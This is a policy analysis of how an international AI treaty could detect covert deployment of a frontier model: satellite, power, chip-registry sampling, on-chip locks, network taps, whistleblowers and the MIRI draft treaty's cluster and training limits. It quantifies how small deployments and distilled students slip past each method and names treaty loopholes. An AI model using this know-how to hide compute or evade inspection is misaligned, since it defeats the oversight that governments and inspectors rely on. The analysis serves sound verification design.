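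Satellites can find large data centers by their size, electrical substations and waste heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so 10,000 H100s give off about 15 megawatts, which an infrared camera may pick up from above. The 57 chips in the cyber example give off 86 kilowatts, which is hard to tell apart from the heat of an ordinary commercial building.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same threshold for facilities that nobody is trying to hide, which include most existing data centers. For a deliberate violation, it is safer to plan with their more pessimistic figure of up to 100,000.

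Power monitoring works for deployments of about the same sizes. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Inspectors could visit every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to confirm that it does what its owner claims. A deployment of 1,000 chips draws only 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories, so inspectors would have far too many sites to visit.

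Satellite images are still valuable for checking what companies and governments declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several, partly because company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

### Counting chips from the factory onward

Of the inspection methods, chip accounting depends least on the size of a deployment. Inspectors record each chip when it leaves the factory and track it until its owner destroys it. If a chip is missing from its registered location, inspectors know something is wrong, whether it went to a large data center or a small office. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research recommends tracking mainly chips rather than data centers, because many data centers do not train AI models and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

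Very few companies can make these chips. The United Nations brief says one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines the process requires, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. China's chip industry is a growing exception, which inspectors would have to monitor separately.

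Under the draft treaty, governments would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that an owner could not report a chip as scrap and keep using it.

Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the locations and owners of random samples. If a fraction m of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

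1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose a state registers a million chips and secretly moves 5,000 of them. Inspectors who check 600 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the state moves only 500, enough to run the 10,000 agents writing short texts with the teacher model, inspectors need about 6,000 checks for the same chance. For the 57 chips in the cyber example, they need more than 50,000. Sampling can detect a diversion of any size, but smaller ones take many more checks.

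Honest mistakes make small diversions even harder to prove. If clerical errors affect one registered chip in a thousand, inspectors who sample 6,000 chips would find about six innocent discrepancies and only three caused by the diversion of 500 chips. They would have to investigate all nine. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

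Sampling also misses chips that never entered the register, such as those smugglers have already brought into China. A register that started with new production would leave all of these out. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so they want governments to track down existing chips too, using sales records, interviews and surveillance of the black market.

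### What a small accounting error leaves

The number of untracked chips is the total stock multiplied by the share that inspectors miss. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, 98.5 percent of chips are tracked under the agreement in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the percentage applies to that stock, 3 million H100-equivalents are untracked, six times as many as the scenario's covert project uses.

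A violator could not use all 3 million untracked chips, because many would presumably belong to unrelated owners in other countries. But running 10,000 agents that read four new tokens for each one they write takes only 2,500 chips with the teacher model, or 750 with the student. The untracked stock is 1,200 times the teacher's requirement and 4,000 times the student's.

The calculation is more favorable for a single country. Pruet and colleagues put the number of AI chips in the United States in early 2026 at more than five million. If the stock were exactly five million, tracking 98.5 percent of it would leave 75,000 chips unmonitored. The table shows how accurate the accounting would have to be to leave fewer chips unmonitored than each use requires.

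| Use | Chips needed | Share of 5 million chips that inspectors must track |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 90% |
| 30,000 research agents, teacher | 11,100 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 agents reading four tokens per token written, teacher | 2,500 | 99.95% |
| The same agents, student | 750 | 99.985% |
| 1,000 cyber attempts a month, teacher | 57 | 99.999% |

Accounting that is 98.5 percent accurate would therefore rule out a project of 500,000 chips in that country, but none of the smaller uses. In the example, distillation raises the required accuracy from 99.95 to 99.985 percent, so inspectors could make less than a third as many errors.

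The 98.5 percent figure is also part of a proposal, and inspectors might not achieve it. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its modeling of covert projects a best guess and says its team members had different intuitions about such projects.

### Devices on and around the chips

Baker and colleagues assess several technical ways to check what a chip is doing and judge that only two, network taps and security features built into the chips, might cover small-scale deployment of a frontier model. Analog sensors and methods that rely on staff probably would not.

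On-chip features could work even on a single chip. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which can keep signed records of the programs it runs. In a stricter version, the chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. This would limit a chip even if inspectors did not know where it was, which none of the other methods can do.

Security is the main obstacle. A state that physically holds a chip has the time and skilled engineers to attack it, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation AI chips could resist such an attack. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, even though the module had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

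Existing chips are also a problem, because engineers can't add most hardware features after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that strong mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to produce new chips or retrofit old ones. Meanwhile, a few dozen older chips would be enough for some of the uses in the first table.

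Network taps copy or record data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later ask for the original data, confirm that it matches the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check it for violations. A deployment of any size leaves fingerprints, because its users have to send it text and receive answers. The auditor still has to choose which data to check, and may miss a small workload if they check only a sample.

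Baker and colleagues also consider taps between the chips inside a cluster. These would reveal more about the teacher than about the student. The teacher occupies at least 25 H100s, which exchange data for every token, while the student can run on one chip that exchanges only text with the outside. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

Both kinds of tap cover only clusters where inspectors have installed them, and on-chip features cover only chips that have them. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about small deployments partly because a model could be encrypted to run only on approved chips, which would let inspectors account for every use. This could contain a model that its developer had declared, but a covert model would not have been encrypted this way, so its owner could run it on any chip without these controls.

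Analog sensors measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and inspectors compare the readings with what the declared work should require. If a job takes longer or uses more power than expected, the chips may be doing something else as well. The comparison is never exact. At a declared site with 100,000 chips and readings accurate to within 2 percent, work equivalent to 2,000 chips could go unexplained, which is more than enough for 10,000 agents writing short texts. Detecting the 57-chip deployment at that site would require accuracy better than 0.06 percent.

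Sensors are better at telling training from inference than at telling permitted inference from forbidden inference. Training and inference produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, but inference looks similar whether the model is permitted or forbidden, so sensors help much less once a covert model is running. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

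### The number of people who know

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful to other states even for a cluster of 16 chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods based on staff would be reliable for small deployments, because these need so few people. They list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a handful of engineers could run a finished model on a few servers.

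If each person who knows about a covert project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that someone reports it within the year is about 94 percent with 287 people and about 10 percent with ten. A state would choose those ten for their loyalty, so the true chance for the smaller group is probably lower.

But the people who trained the model also know about it. The state had to train the teacher first, which probably took a much larger team than operating the model does, and any member of that team could report the project years later. Distillation does not remove this risk, and it adds slightly to it if the owner brings in specialists to train the student. Baker and colleagues' doubts therefore apply most strongly when a small group deploys a covert model it had no part in training, for example after obtaining a copy.

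Inspectors can also encourage staff to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards, anonymous reporting, and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a government would find it harder to silence someone unnoticed. Interviews might expose a violation even if nobody intends to report it, since a large group may struggle to tell the same false story. These methods need no new technology, but they will become less effective if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people have to know about a violation.

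### Several weak methods together

No single method reliably finds a deployment of a few hundred chips, but the owner has to evade all of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares using them together to layering slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

Suppose five independent methods each have a 5 percent chance per year of exposing a small deployment. Together they have a 23 percent chance of exposing it in one year and a 54 percent chance over three. If the owner needs the model for only two months, the chance falls to about 4 percent. A long research program is therefore much more likely to be found than a short operation on the same number of chips.

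A modest chance of discovery may be enough to deter a state. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the condition from a model in cryptography, where cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

To deter a state, the penalty has to be more than about four times the gain if the chance of detection is 23 percent, and about 24 times the gain if it is 4 percent. Sanctions might deter a state from using a covert model for commercial advantage. They are less likely to deter one that expects to gain a decisive weapon, particularly if success would leave other states unable to punish it.

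### What the MIRI draft treaty would allow

Scher and colleagues' draft requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

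The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²². If a developer continues to train an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training. The table applies these limits to the teacher and student, and includes the teacher's computation during distillation as well as the student's training.

| Activity | Size | Status under the draft |
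|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Distilling on 1 trillion tokens, new student | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | needs approval |
| The same run, starting from a published model | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Distilling on 6.4 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | below every training limit |
| Distilling on 2 billion of the student's own tokens | 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | below every training limit |
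| Running the student on one H100 | 1 chip | below the cluster limit |
| Running the teacher on four servers | 32 chips | declared facility only |

The two smaller distillation runs would not need approval on the basis of their size, although their teacher took more than nine times the computation the treaty allows. Drafters could close this gap by adding the teacher's training computation to the student's total. Any student of a banned teacher would then be illegal too, however little computation its own training took. Inspectors would still need evidence of which teacher the student was distilled from.

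The cluster limit has a similar weakness because it measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because speed matters most in training, but inference is often limited by memory first. Nvidia's H200 chips have more memory than H100s but are no faster at arithmetic, so sixteen of them count as 16 H100-equivalents. Together they have 2,256 GB of memory, enough to hold the teacher's 2,000 GB of parameters. A limit on total memory as well as speed would bring such a cluster under monitoring.

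One H100 running the student is well within the limit either way. Sixteen H100s could serve about 70 agents with long histories at the rate used for the first table. A cluster of that size would be legal, so an inspector who found one would have to examine the model itself to show a violation.

The limit does apply to 10,000 agents, since even the student needs at least 150 chips. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together over a network. It is less clear how the draft would treat separate copies of a model that never exchange data. Baker and colleagues' definition avoids this ambiguity by counting all the chips a single entity controls, wherever they are.

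Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty concentrates on training. They argue that governments should stop AI development before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run, because controlling inference would take more invasive measures. If a covert model already existed, inspectors would most need rules on inference, where the treaty is weakest.

### The cost of a lower limit

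Governments could respond by lowering the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be harder to find. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so each reduction would cover many more owners but only a small share of the remaining chips.

A limit of one chip would affect a very large number of innocent people. Suppose it covered a million owners, one of whom was running a covert model, and inspectors' tests wrongly flagged one innocent owner in a thousand. Inspectors would then have to investigate about 1,000 innocent owners along with the guilty one.

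A limit based on computing power also cannot distinguish harmful uses from ordinary ones at this scale. Puri found that ordinary workloads can need more computing power than the harmful campaigns he simulated. A limit low enough to prevent the campaigns would therefore restrict much legitimate work.

The rules may have little direct economic cost as long as they apply mainly to data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the rules in *AI 2040* would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. A 3 percent increase would cancel about a month of that decline. The article distinguishes this economic cost from the burden of enforcement, which can expand a government's power over its citizens. Enforcement would become the greater burden if inspectors had to check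 offices and homes.

Small models might also run in equipment outside data centers. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A model that fits on one chip could be useful in a missile or drone, and states rarely let foreign inspectors examine the computers in those weapons.

Any fixed limit would also become less effective over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how falling costs give more actors a reason to acquire a dangerous capability, which puts more strain on the rules meant to contain it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to keep the same protection, governments would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, about two after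 two years, and less than a single H100 before the end of the third.

To avoid this, their draft would ban research that would make AI training much more efficient. They concede that such bans are normally a bad idea, but think ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous without one. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.
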